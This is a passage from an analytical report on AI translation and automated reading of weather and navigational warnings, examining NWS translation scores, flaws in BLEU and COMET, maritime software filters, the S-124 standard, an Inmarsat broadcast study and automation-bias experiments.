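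Reusing approved translations saves time on stock phrases, but it also repeats any mistakes in them. When LILT's linguists went through about 44,000 sentences from San Juan to train a Spanish model for the whole country, they removed over 9,000 instances of inconsistent phrasing, outdated terms and similar faults. Many came from small human errors or changes in the office's preferences over the years.

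Some correct translations would not be understood everywhere. San Juan's forecasters had always used "tronada" for a thunderstorm, but Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise the word, so the national model now uses "tormenta eléctrica" or "tormenta". The linguists also added about 200 artificial sentences with interchangeable days, temperatures and winds to train the model on common forecast patterns.

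The programme later added Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. Each custom model starts with about 60,000 to 80,000 words of weather text. Professional translators and bilingual meteorologists then correct a selection of products from different seasons, regions and hazards, so that the model isn't trained only on text about hurricanes.

In San Juan, translating a public hurricane advisory used to take 45 minutes to an hour. In 2023 it took 5–7 minutes. LILT's word prediction score, which compares the words the model proposes with the translator's edits, rose from an estimated 65% before training to 95% in 2022 and 99% in 2023. At 99%, the translator would change about three words in a 300-word advisory. The score may somewhat overstate the quality of the translations, because a busy forecaster can accept a suggestion that is merely adequate, and the forecasters whose edits produced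 the score had also trained the model.

A bigger problem is that LILT does not calculate this score when its model translates without a person, which is how the agency produces its automatic translations. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news release *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings* quotes Trujillo-Falcón on "accuracy scores above 95%". These appear to be the word prediction scores, and if so, they don't apply to an unreviewed warning on the public website.

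### The 2025 interruption and the service since

In April 2025 the translations stopped. The agency's spokesperson said the contract with the provider had lapsed, O'Malley (2025) reported in *National Weather Service no longer translating products*. A new rule requiring department-level review of every contract over $100,000 had delayed the replacement, according to MeriTalk's *NWS Scales Back AI Weather Translations Amid Funding, Planning Gaps*. On 24 April, the agency's parent body announced that it had reinstated the contract and expected translations to be working by the 28th, Eos (2025) reported. A week after the announcement, staff were still restarting the last few sites, according to a story reposted by Giving Compass.

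LILT's models worked as well in April as in March, so measuring translation quality would not have predicted this failure. People who relied on the Spanish or Vietnamese warnings lost all of them at once, during tornado season. According to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026), the new contract also cut annual spending from about $1 million to $600,000, limited the agency's ability to improve its models and ruled out work on new languages before April 2026.

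The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weather Safety* (2026) found that the National Weather Service's AI translation program had no measurable performance goals. In December 2025 the program was translating into five languages at the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of forecast offices. MeriTalk puts the number of offices at 36. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program*, a conference poster by the developers, Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2026), claims 31 offices and "up to 12 languages". The poster doesn't list the twelve, and GAO's five is the safer figure for the end of 2025.

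Since the 2025 season, the Hurricane Center has officially issued Spanish translations of its main storm products. Translations for the central Pacific, and for storms that have moved inland, remain experimental, and the National Weather Service is collecting comments on them until 30 November 2027. According to its *Public Information Statement 25-34* (2026), the agency "will not review every product's translation prior to issuance". Each translation includes a Spanish disclaimer that it may contain omissions and errors and that the English text is the authorised version. In August 2026, the agency's page *NWS Product Translations* still described the translation website as experimental.

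The National Weather Service's translation website shows the English and the translation together (*Experimental NWS Translation Website*, 2025), so even readers with no English can check that the times and wind speeds match. But the readers who most need the translation are least able to follow the advice to consult the English when in doubt, and they may see no reason to doubt a fluent translation.

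### Two ways to reverse a warning

Suppose a Spanish-speaking port publishes this invented warning: "Se ruega a los buques no pasar al norte de la boya hasta nuevo aviso." A correct translation is "Vessels are requested not to pass north of the buoy until further notice." If the program drops the word "no", the result is "Vessels are requested to pass north of the buoy until further notice." This is a plausible instruction in correct English, but it directs ships into the danger.

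The second example is an invented French warning about a lighthouse: "Phare du Cap Noir. Feu éteint." In nautical French, "feu" means a light, so the warning means that the light is unlit. In everyday French, "feu" can also mean a fire and "éteint" can mean "extinguished", so a program not trained on nautical language could produce "Cap Noir lighthouse. Fire extinguished." An officer reading this would conclude that an emergency was over and still expect to see the light.

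Errors of the second kind have happened with weather terms. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook automatically translated a Spanish post by the Hurricane Center back into English and turned "marejada ciclónica", or storm surge, into "cyclonic dizziness". Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues suspect that Facebook's model had not learned weather terms. Readers noticed this error because the phrase is absurd, but an error like "fire extinguished" is more dangerous because it makes sense and is easier to miss.

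A translation can also weaken a warning without reversing it. In 1987, a tornado injured or killed 151 of the 183 residents of Saragosa, Texas, where many people spoke only Spanish. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign writes that the local Spanish-language radio station had broadcast the warning, but that a literal translation failed because "warning" has no Spanish equivalent. That is a little too simple, as Spanish has "aviso" and "advertencia". But US forecasters use "watch" for a possible tornado and "warning" for one that is imminent or already there, and a dictionary translation may not convey that difference.

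### Why general quality scores miss these errors

BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation, compares a program's output with a human translation by counting the runs of one to four words that they share. Let p1 be the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, p2 the share of two-word runs, and so on. Then

BLEU = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4).

B is a penalty for output that is too short. For an output of c words and a human version of r words, B is e^(1 − r/c) when c is less than r, and 1 otherwise. People usually multiply the result by 100.

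The table compares the sentence that lost its "not" with a safe rewording: "Ships are asked not to go north of the buoy until further notice."

| | Lost "not" | Safe rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 12 of 12 | 10 of 13 |
| Two-word runs | 10 of 11 | 7 of 12 |
| Three-word runs | 8 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Four-word runs | 6 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Length penalty B | 0.92 | 1 |
| BLEU | 77 | 53 |

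The dangerous translation scores 24 BLEU points higher than the other one. Linguists advising the NWS treat a BLEU score above 50 as good, so both would count as good. BLEU gives a missing "not" no more weight than any other missing word, and averaging over thousands of sentences would make the error even harder to see.

The NWS found BLEU insufficient for judging meaning and added four other scores. It now relies mainly on BLEU and COMET, which uses a neural network to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. It also uses back translation, in which a separate model translates the Spanish back into English. Software can then score the result against the original, and a reviewer who knows no Spanish can look for differences between the two English texts.

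Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues illustrate the scores with the title "Tropical Weather Outlook". The Spanish machine translation was identical to the human one. The French machine translation was less exact because it used "prévisions" (forecast) instead of the human translator's "aperçu" (overview).

| | Spanish | French | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back translation | Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics | Tropical weather forecast | | |
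| BLEU | 6.6 | 0.0 | above 50 | below 15 |
| Fuzzy matching | 42 | 69 | above 70 | below 50 |
| chrF++ (shared letters) | 29.6 | 38.7 | above 50 | below 30 |
| COMET | 0.723 | 0.942 | above 0.7 | below 0.3 |
| Edit rate | 200 | 33.3 | below 30 | above 70 |

Four of the five scores rate the perfect Spanish translation as bad, and four of the five rate the French higher. The edit rate shows why. Translated back into English, the Spanish has seven words, of which only "weather" matches, so turning it into the three-word original takes six edits, or 200%. The French needs one edit in three words. The developers chose the phrase to illustrate how the scores work and point out that BLEU is unreliable on such short texts. But warnings contain many short phrases, and COMET, the score meant to capture meaning, also rated the less exact translation higher.

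Back translation would expose the lost "not", as long as someone reads both English sentences. Staff who check only low-scoring sentences will probably never see one that scores 77. Back translation could miss the lighthouse error entirely, because the natural French for "fire extinguished" includes "feu éteint", so the message may come back unchanged and get a perfect score.

Three of the scores (chrF++, the edit rate and fuzzy matching) also tended to be too low on texts with names and numbers, which don't need translating and may make up most of a navigational warning. Comparing the numbers with the original digit by digit would be more useful there, as it is for extraction. Negatives are harder to check this way because Spanish often uses two negative words where English uses one, and "unlit" becomes "apagado", which contains no negative.

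### Weighting errors by severity

A bilingual reviewer can instead mark each error and rate its severity, using a translators' framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Suppose a minor error adds 1 penalty point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. The safe rewording about the buoy would get no penalty points, because "ships" and "asked" are not errors. The lost "not" would add 25, so this method ranks the two translations correctly.

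The total can still mislead. In a hypothetical test on 1,000 warnings, system A makes 400 minor errors, 20 major ones and no critical ones, for 500 points. System B makes 100 minor errors, 20 major ones and 8 critical ones, for 400 points. B has the better score, although it reversed the meaning of eight warnings. A would score better only if each critical error counted for more than 37.5 points. Most captains would surely accept far more than 37 clumsy phrases to avoid one instruction to sail into danger. Publishing the number of critical errors separately is simpler than arguing about their weight.

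The reviewer also needs maritime knowledge. A translator who didn't know that an unreliable light may still be lit might regard "unlit" for "unreliable" as a minor error. Reviewing is also slow. The NWS collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public and sends poorly rated translations to human reviewers. This takes less work, but someone who reads only Spanish cannot tell that a "no" is missing from the translation.

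### Major and minor languages

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues do not publish error rates by language, so the size of the gap between Spanish and Samoan in this service is unknown, but there are reasons to expect Spanish to be more accurate. The San Juan archive provided about 44,000 sentences for Spanish. At 15 words each, that would be 660,000 words, or eight to eleven times what the agency uses to start a new model. Experienced forecasters also corrected the Spanish translations every day, while the agency wants to use automatic translation for languages that none of its staff can read. Many indigenous and Alaska Native languages don't have enough written text to train a model at all.

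Back translation is also less helpful in a minor language, because the model that translates back into English is likely to be weak as well. Suppose each direction gets 98% of sentences right, errors are independent, and none of them cancel out. About 4 sentences in 100 will come back different, few enough for a reviewer to check them all. If each direction gets only 80% right, 36 in 100 will. In 16 of those, the warning was translated correctly and only the return translation was wrong. The agency has no one who knows the language, so it can't tell these 16 from the 20 in which the warning itself was mistranslated.

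The choice of languages favours large groups too. The NWS prioritised languages with at least 200,000 US speakers who have limited English. Its transmission systems handle only the most common Latin characters, which is a problem for Chinese and accented letters.

For phone alerts, the NWS uses templates instead of automatic translation into Spanish, partly because of the character limits. Phone companies have until 12 June 2028 to support alerts in 13 languages and American Sign Language, according to the New York Attorney General's *La Fiscal General James Celebra la Ampliación del Sistema de Alertas*. GAO describes these alerts as templates too. A template can't explain an unusual hazard, but a fluent speaker needs to check each template only once. For a language with few translators, a few dozen checked phrases such as "light unlit" and "do not pass north of" may therefore be safer than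 a model that can translate any text.

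## Systems in use and on trial

The US National Weather Service has published some scores for its translation models, but a limited search found no error rate for any of the systems described here that read maritime warnings. Nearly all the information about these systems comes from the organisations that build or sell them.

### Foreign notices at the UK Hydrographic Office

UKHO writes the ADMIRALTY Sailing Directions, books of coastal descriptions and advice covering the whole world. Its staff correct them using foreign Notices to Mariners, which often arrive as PDFs with tables, descriptive passages and coordinates in many formats. *How AI can assist in hydrographic workflows* (2026) is UKHO's interview with Hannah Brown, one of its senior data scientists, who uses large language models to extract the important facts from these documents as structured data. Staff could then compare notices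 from different regions or look up every other publication that covers the same coordinates.

Brown says the aim is structured and reliable extraction, but she gives no error rate and doesn't say who checks the output. She describes most of the benefits in the future tense, so it is unclear whether the Sailing Directions teams already depend on the system.

This seems a sensible place to use a language model, because Notices to Mariners are less urgent than radio warnings and the staff have the original document. But the planned cross-checks depend on correct extraction. If the model makes the decimal mistake described earlier and puts a light 16 miles from its true position, a search by coordinates will bring up the publications for the wrong stretch of water, and these may not include the entry that needs changing. Staff will probably open the PDF and find the error if it creates an apparent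 conflict, but they have no reason to look if it hides a real one. Searching by the light's name as well as its position would catch some of these cases.

UKHO staff have processed such notices by hand for years, so UKHO could measure how often this happens by running the model on old notices and comparing the results with the corrections staff made at the time. It may already have done so without publishing the figures.

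Brown also hopes to have a model write sailing directions for a single voyage. A navigator would plot a route on an electronic chart and receive directions for that route. UKHO and Shom, the French hydrographic office, have built a first proof of concept, which she says shows the idea is feasible. Errors would be harder to spot here than in extraction, because a reviewer can check extracted fields against one document, but a navigator can't easily tell whether the directions omit a rock.

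### An uncrewed vessel in Plymouth

In October 2025, UKHO and Marine AI, a Plymouth company that makes software for autonomous vessels, began an eight-month project to let an uncrewed vessel act on official navigational texts. Such vessels currently depend on human operators to interpret these texts, according to ADS Advance's *World-first research project launched in Plymouth* (2025). Marine AI planned to train its language model further on Sailing Directions and radio navigation warnings, and to build AI agents that turn the texts into structured data for GuardianAI, its control software. The project was to end in spring 2026 with simulations and a live demonstration by the vessel *Oceanus12*.

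The eight months ended around the beginning of June 2026. A limited search found reports of the launch but none of the demonstration, so it isn't known whether it took place or what happened. Research projects often finish late and companies don't always announce their results, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of failure. The only public claims about the system therefore date from before anyone had tested it on the water. At the launch, Marine AI's technical director spoke of "proving this capability on the water".

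A successful demonstration would not prove much about safety. Suppose *Oceanus12* had received 20 different warnings and acted correctly on all of them. By the same calculation as before, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The simulations could be more informative, since a computer can quickly run through thousands of old warnings. The developers would still need a person's reading of each warning to compare with the model's.

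Mistakes also have different consequences when there is no officer on board. If software on a crewed ship misreads the hours of a missile firing, the officer may still read the original text or see the patrol boats. The Plymouth project aims to let vessels respond "without waiting for human interpretation". GuardianAI has an interface for human operators that might show the warning beside the model's reading, but ADS Advance doesn't describe such a check. False alarms also matter more, because a control system might steer into another ship's path to avoid an obstacle that an officer could see wasn't there.

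Sailing Directions are probably harder to convert than warnings. An invented example is "Vessels should give the headland a wide berth in strong south-westerly winds." A careful captain would choose a distance to suit the ship and the sea that day, but a control system needs a distance for "wide berth" and a wind speed for "strong", and the text contains neither. A model can produce plausible numbers, but they would not come from UKHO.

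### What a filter hides

Some products for yachts and merchant ships are already on sale. PredictWind, a marine forecasting company, launched Extreme Weather Alerts on 1 April, apparently in 2025. Its software analyses the official weather texts that ships receive through GMDSS, the worldwide distress and safety radio system that includes NAVTEX and SafetyNET, and sends a phone notification when a text concerns a place the user has saved. Sail-World's *PredictWind introduces mobile alerts for extreme weather forecasts from GMDSS*, the source for these claims, reproduces the company's own announcement. The company attributes the analysis to "AI algorithms" but doesn't specify whether these are a language model, a trained classifier or something simpler.

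As PredictWind points out, official weather bulletins are long, and a sailor has to search them for the few lines that apply to the boat's position. The company sensibly links every alert to the full text. If an alert looks odd, the user can read the forecaster's words and decide whether the software misinterpreted them.

That link only helps with false alarms. When the software misses a gale warning, there is no alert to tap on, and users would have to read the bulletins themselves to find the error, which is the work the product is meant to save them.

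Some warnings would not reach the user even if the software understood every word. PredictWind lists thunderstorms, high winds and tropical cyclones among the hazards it covers, but not fog or icing, although ice on the superstructure can capsize a small vessel. Alerts also depend on saved locations. A yacht making 6 knots is 144 nautical miles from its harbour after a day, so a sailor who saved only the harbour will get alerts for weather that no longer matters and may get none for the weather ahead. The phone also needs an internet connection to receive alerts, which a small boat may not have offshore.

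Matching a text to a place can also cause errors. A bulletin might, for example, predict storm-force winds within 180 miles of a low's center in its southern half, with the low moving north-east at 25 knots. To decide whether a saved anchorage is at risk, a program has to calculate where the center will be each hour and how far it will be from the anchorage. A program that recognized the word "storm" but used only the low's starting position could misplace the center by 300 miles after 12 hours.

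Sofar Ocean shows navigational warnings on the map in Wayfinder, its routing tool for ships. Users can switch six categories on and off: military exercises, cables and pipelines, search and rescue, dangers and hazards, other, and uncategorized. In its manual, Sofar attributes the categories to the NAVAREA coordinators and does not claim to use AI. It explains that coordinators in some zones don't categorize their warnings, and asks users to check the "Uncategorized" layer as well.

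That is good advice, because the layer could contain any share of the relevant warnings. Suppose a coordinator sends out 100 warnings about dangers and gives a category to 70 of them. An officer who switches on only "Danger & Hazard" will miss at least 30, so recall can't be higher than 70% even if every label is right and all the software works correctly. If most of the unlabelled warnings come from a few coordinators, the layer may be nearly complete in one sea and nearly empty in the next. An officer who learned to trust it on one voyage could then have an accident on another.

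The categories are also broad. The failed light at Archer Point could go under "Danger & Hazard" or "Other", and two coordinators might well choose differently. Clicking on a warning in Sofar's tool shows its number, its full text and its dates if available, so a wrong category is easy to notice once the warning is on the screen. As with PredictWind, the problem is warnings that don't appear on the screen. Sofar describes the feature as a supplement to the official broadcasts, which the ship must still receive.

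Older software of this kind is used on ships' bridges. According to the IHO's *S-124 Principles* (2019), some makers of ECDIS, the electronic chart system many ships use to navigate, offer a connection to the NAVTEX or SafetyNET receiver. A text converter looks for positions in each incoming message and marks them on the chart with the maker's own symbol. Here, too, an officer used to seeing warnings on the chart may miss one if the converter failed to recognise its position, perhaps because of a stray space.

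Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships, independently assessed a camera system from Orca AI that detects other vessels and objects. It sent an assessor on an 828-mile voyage between Italy, Montenegro and Malta, and combined precision and recall with the crew's opinions, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*. A limited search found no independent test of a product that reads warnings. Such a test would be much cheaper, since the assessor could stay ashore and run a few thousand old messages through the product.

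### Inmarsat's study of 106,975 broadcasts

The Inmarsat figures used earlier in the calculations about rare messages come from a study published in September 2026. It covers more maritime warnings than any test described so far, but it describes the broadcasts rather than testing software that reads them.

Inmarsat also breaks down the weather hazards in its broadcasts. Storms made up 75%, gales 20%, tropical cyclones 4% and icing less than 1%. It counted 741 distress calls in 2025, after 801 in 2024 and 788 in 2023. About 72% of calls came from the Indian and Pacific Ocean regions. Tankers made 203 of the 2025 calls, almost twice as many as bulk carriers, according to Viasat's *New Inmarsat Maritime safety data hub insights* (2026), a press release by Inmarsat's parent company.

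#### How the analysts sorted the texts

The header of a broadcast gives its urgency, but a person or a program had to read the text to tell a gale from a storm. Viasat credits the data analysts of SeaFocus, a consultancy. MundoMaritimo, a Chilean trade publication, adds that the study also drew on interviews with specialists. None of the three explains how the analysts classified the messages or checked the results. They also don't mention AI in the classification, so the study shouldn't be cited as an example of AI use, though AI use can't be ruled out.

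Forecasters use "gale" for winds of about 34 to 47 knots and "storm" for stronger ones, so gales are more common. Inmarsat nevertheless counted almost four times as many storms as gales, which suggests that its method affected the result. A search for the word "storm" could explain this, because it would also count tropical storms, thunderstorms and bulletins that report no storm warnings. Analysts might also have made the reasonable choice to file any bulletin that mentions both under "storm", the worse hazard. Without a description of the method, a reader can't tell which of these happened.

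Inmarsat reports in its list of hazards that cyclones were the subject of over 99% of urgent *weather* broadcasts. In its key findings, it applies that figure to *all* urgent safety broadcasts, which is impossible because 15.4% of them weren't about weather. MundoMaritimo made a similar mistake in its summary of the study, applying the 75% figure for storms to the urgent weather messages, almost all of which were about cyclones.

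#### Ten warnings before each distress call

The study claims that ships had been warned before they called for help. Under the heading "Weather warnings precede distress. The data proves it," Inmarsat writes that an average of about 10 weather messages went out in the 12 hours before each distress event.

The number needs to be compared with how many messages go out in 12 hours when nobody is in distress. Inmarsat puts the volume at 7,000 to 10,000 weather messages a month, which averages about 115 to 164 worldwide every 12 hours. If these were spread evenly over the 21 METAREAs, each area would get 5 to 8 messages in any 12 hours, with or without an accident.

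Two of these assumptions may be wrong, and they would affect the result in opposite ways. The monthly range may cover all subjects, because 106,975 broadcasts a year is 8,915 a month, close to the middle of the range. The cyclone figures give a lower estimate for weather alone. Cyclones account for about 2,330 urgent broadcasts and 4% of weather hazards. If each broadcast counts as one hazard, there were at least 2,330/0.04, or about 58,000, weather broadcasts in the year.

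An even spread over the 21 areas is also unlikely, because five are in the Arctic, where there are few ships and Inmarsat's satellites, which sit above the equator, reach only part of the sea. Leaving those five out raises the average for the rest.

| Weather messages | Areas that share them | Expected in any 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000–10,000 a month | 21 | 5.5–7.8 |
| 7,000–10,000 a month | 16 | 7.2–10.3 |
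| 58,000 a year | 21 | 3.8 |
| 58,000 a year | 16 | 5.0 |

Inmarsat's figure of 10 is therefore between one and about two and a half times the normal number. All four rows are based on the assumption that Inmarsat counted only messages for the METAREA from which the call came. Inmarsat doesn't say so, but a worldwide count would have been well over 10.

Even a real excess may have nothing to do with dangerous weather. Suppose ten busy areas get 11 messages each in every 12 hours and eleven quiet ones get 3 each. That makes 143 worldwide, well within Inmarsat's range, and an average of 6.8 per area. If 90% of distress calls come from the busy areas because most ships are there, the average number of messages before a call is 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 3, or 10.2, even though the weather has no influence on the calls in this example.

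Inmarsat also reports that about 1,029 weather messages preceded October's distress calls. If there were 10 messages per call, October had about 103 calls, compared with a monthly average of 62. With fewer calls, the average would have been more than 10 messages per call. October may have been a bad month, but Inmarsat doesn't explain the figure.

A fairer comparison would count, for each distress call, the messages for the same area in the same hours a week earlier and a week later. If those counts also averaged 10, the messages before a call would be no sign of trouble. Inmarsat lets users download its data, so an outsider may be able to make this comparison if the files include broadcasts that didn't precede a call.

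The press release is more cautious than the website. Viasat writes that the warnings can't be interpreted as the cause of incidents, and that the study found "several instances" of distress calls from areas where a weather warning had been delivered. Several instances among 741 calls is a much weaker finding than 10 warnings before each call. A METAREA can cover a large part of an ocean, so most of the 10 messages may have concerned weather far from the ship. Inmarsat attributes about 60% of maritime incidents to machinery failure, although bad weather can make a failed engine much more dangerous.

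The study will probably appeal to companies that sell alert software, because it seems to show that crews are ignoring useful warnings. To support that conclusion, it would have to show that the warnings covered the ships' positions and that the crews could have acted on them.

### Writing warnings as data

Much of the software described above recovers facts that someone ashore already had in structured form. The coordinator who announces the fault at Archer Point can look up the light's exact position, but then types it into a sentence, and a program on the ship tries to extract it. It would be simpler to keep the information structured throughout.

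*INAUT, a Controlled Language for the French Coast Pilot Books Instructions nautiques* (Haralambous, Sauvage-Vincent and Puentes, 2014) describes an early attempt to restrict the sentences themselves. INAUT is a simplified French designed for Shom's equivalent of the Sailing Directions rather than for radio warnings, but the idea could apply to both. It has a large vocabulary and a very small grammar, in which each sentence typically states one relation between two things, such as "The bay is bounded to the north-west by the cape". Each place name is linked to an area on the map, and a phrase such as "to the north of" makes the program calculate a new area from the old one. The program can therefore store every sentence as data without having to infer its meaning.

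A contributor, such as a port officer, would type an update into a web page, which would check the words and grammar and suggest corrections. A human controller would check the meaning. Updates from trusted contributors would go straight into the database, where the controller could still reverse them, while other updates would wait for approval. This would save the controller time, but a trusted contributor's mistake could be in use before the controller sees it.

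The system could also work in reverse and write the books from the database. It would first produce plain INAUT sentences, then join them and replace repeated names with pronouns to make the text read better. Haralambous and colleagues proposed that a navigator could draw an area on an electronic chart and get a text suited to the ship's size and the time of day, much like the idea UKHO and Shom tested with language models about twelve years later. INAUT's rules could put sentences in an awkward order, but every statement comes from a database entry, so the text couldn't include a made-up rock. The paper presents a design with worked examples and gives no error rates.

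S-124 goes further by replacing most of the sentences with fields. IHO's *S-124 Navigational Warnings* (2023), the first edition of the specification, is described here, and details may differ in the second edition that has since replaced it. Each warning is a small, separate file. It must have one preamble, which gives the series, number and general type of warning, and it can have any number of parts, each with its own hazard and position. For a new wreck with a buoy beside it, the coordinator fills in one part for each. For a failed light, the coordinator can mark the light as a point and add the area from which ships would normally see it. A ship 15 miles from Archer Point could then learn about the fault even though the light is off the edge of the screen.

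A program on the ship reads these fields directly, so it doesn't need a language model or even a keyword rule. That removes many of the errors described earlier, but some now occur ashore instead.

| Error in reading free text | How S-124 avoids it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes read as decimals | Positions are in decimal degrees | The coordinator's system converts the position wrongly |
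| Local time confused with UTC | All times must be in UTC | Someone enters a local time |
| Wreck and buoy swapped | Each has its own part | Someone enters the positions the wrong way round |
| Hazard misclassified | The coordinator picks a numbered code | The coordinator picks the wrong code |
| Wrong warning cancelled | The cancellation identifies series and number in separate fields | The coordinator enters the wrong number |

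An error made ashore also looks more trustworthy than a garbled NAVTEX message. S-124 allows seven decimal places for a position, a precision of about one centimetre. The specification partly compensates with a field for position quality, which is "approximate" unless the coordinator has good reason to choose another value.

#### Mistakes that pass the checks

Producers must run automatic checks on a file's format, conformity with the standard and logical consistency before they release it. A file can pass a format check and still be badly wrong. The first worked example in IHO's *S-124 Data Capture and Encoding Guide* (2023) is a missing buoy in the Irish Sea off Northern Ireland, but the position given, 50-00.30N 006-02.00W, is off Land's End, at the south-western tip of England. All of Northern Ireland is north of 54 degrees, so the drafters probably meant 54-00.30N, 240 nautical miles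 further north. Because 50-00.30N is a valid latitude, a program would catch the error only if it compared the position with the name of the area.

Choosing a code can be difficult too. S-124 has separate codes for buoys that are adrift, missing, moved or off position. IHO's *Proposal on Adding an Appendix for Enumeration Codes and Definitions List* (2024) explains that an adrift buoy has broken loose and its location is known, while a missing one is nowhere near its charted place. A moved buoy has been relocated on purpose, whereas wind or current has dragged an off-position buoy from its place. A captain who reports that "the buoy isn't where it should be" could mean any of the four. The coordinator must choose one, and the uncertainty in the report is lost unless the coordinator also describes it in the remarks.

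If none of the 19 general types fits, the coordinator can write "other" followed by a few words. The remarks are also free text and can contain the most important fact. One of IHO's older draft examples is a warning about a broken fog signal on a North Sea gas platform. The codes show only that the warning concerns an aid to navigation, under lights and fog signals. The word INOPERATIVE is in the text, so a program that read only the codes would miss that the signal was broken.

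The standard had mistakes when member states voted on its second edition. Australia noticed that the official schema, the file programs use to check a warning's structure, gave its version as 1.0.0 instead of 2.0.0. Canada found that the schema made the language field optional, although the specification requires it, and that it left out how many times some fields could occur. A program that used this schema could have accepted a warning without a language and rejected a valid one with two remarks. Thirty-six of the 37 states that replied still supported the new edition, and IHO (2025) reports that it corrected these faults.

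#### A list that can delete warnings

The first edition of S-124 also requires the chart system itself to compare the latest in-force bulletin with the warnings on board, and to treat any earlier warning that isn't listed as no longer valid. This is useful if the ship missed a cancellation. But if a coordinator accidentally omits a warning about a wreck, the wreck could disappear from the charts of every ship that receives the bulletin.

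The IHO tells coordinators not to use the list to cancel warnings, and cancelled warnings remain in a separate list on the ship for review. Neither rule would alert an officer who didn't know that the wreck warning was missing from the list. Before the coordinator sends the list, a program ashore could compare it with the previous one and prompt the coordinator to confirm each number that had dropped out without a cancellation.

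In 2026 the IHO's committee on navigational warnings discussed ending the bulletins as part of the move to S-124, but its members couldn't agree (IHO, 2026).

The specification is more careful about filters than most of the products described above. By default, the ship's system shows every warning on the chart. The officer can mark a warning as irrelevant to the route, for example because the danger is in water too shallow for the ship to enter. The warning then disappears from the chart but stays in a list that the officer can open at any time. This works well as long as the route stays the same. If the captain later changes course to avoid a storm, as the captain of *El Faro* did, the new route may lead straight to a wreck that the officer took off the chart.

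### Why free text will last

In *The S-100 framework is now operational*, IHO invites member states to start producing, testing and using S-124 and six related standards. All seven are part of S-100, IHO's framework for a new generation of digital charts. S-124 is therefore official, but few ships can use it yet. Shipowners have been allowed to fit S-100 chart systems since 1 January 2026. These systems become the norm only for equipment fitted after 1 January 2029, according to The Nautical Institute's *New charting standards, routeing, and gyros* (2026). A ship with an older system may keep it for many years after that.

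The coordinators will need time as well. The targets that the warnings committee endorsed in 2026 are as follows.

| Share of services that issue S-124 | NAVAREA warnings | Coastal warnings by satellite and NAVTEX |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2028 | 2029 |
| 70% | 2030 | 2031 |
| 100% | 2032 | 2033 |

Eight or nine of the 21 NAVAREAs are due to issue S-124 warnings by 2028. These targets cover producing the data, so they don't show how many ships will be able to receive it. The IHO reports that S-100 trials at sea showed clear benefits in narrow waters and near ports, but also problems with connections, real-time delivery and display design.

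S-124 files are hard to deliver by maritime radio because they can be as large as 50 kilobytes. NAVTEX sends about seven characters a second, so even a 5-kilobyte file would take around 12 minutes, longer than a station's usual ten-minute turn. IHO's committee therefore prefers to send the files over internet connections. ABS's *Brief* (2026) reports that the IMO's navigation sub-committee finished draft guidance on such connections in June 2026 and that a senior committee is due to consider it in December. The sub-committee also updated its plan for NAVDAT, a digital radio service that could carry S-124 files. The IMO intends NAVDAT to complement NAVTEX rather than replace it.

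S-124 doesn't cover weather warnings. The IHO allocated a number, S-415, for a standard on marine weather features only in May 2026 (IHO, 2026), and a finished product is still a long way off. By Inmarsat's count, weather accounts for more than four-fifths of urgent broadcasts. Language models will therefore remain useful for reading storm warnings much longer than for reading warnings about wrecks and lights. They will also remain useful for reading foreign Notices to Mariners for as long as other countries publish them as PDFs.

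During these years, coordinators will have to issue many warnings twice, once as data and once as text. The UK has tried making both from the same database, so that nobody has to convert one into the other. IHO's *UK S124 Development* (2024) reports that templates could produce simple warnings in the traditional wording without further editing, but a person would need to edit the text of complex ones before it went out.

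The editing step also creates a small risk. If the editor notices a wrong position and corrects it only in the text, the NAVTEX message will be right but the S-124 file will still be wrong. A ship that receives both will have two official versions of the warning under the same number, and its chart will show the wrong position.

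## Experiments on how well people catch machine errors

The UK's trial of automatic templates relies on an editor to catch mistakes in a warning before it goes out, and most of the other systems described so far rely on a similar human check. Psychologists have studied how often people miss a machine's errors, mainly in students, pilots and doctors. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, without enough checking.

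Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer might head for a wreck that the route display doesn't show. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. The captain of *El Faro* came close to this when he steered by an out-of-date map while newer forecasts were available.

### Silent aids and false prompts

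In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared how people did the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) summarises it, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when they passed a point on the map or when a gauge went into the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

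Each student faced 100 events. The aid stayed silent on six and gave a false instruction on six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the six events without a prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

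The students did better overall with the aid, even though it failed on 12 events. With it, they gave about 0.13 more correct responses per event when it worked and about 0.52 fewer when it failed. At those rates, the aid would have done more harm than good only if it had failed on more than about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important, but some warnings matter more than others.

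On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still missed two-fifths of the events it left out. They already knew the aid made mistakes, so a disclaimer that software makes mistakes would have given them no new information. Students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, but perhaps they had noticed more failures because they checked more.

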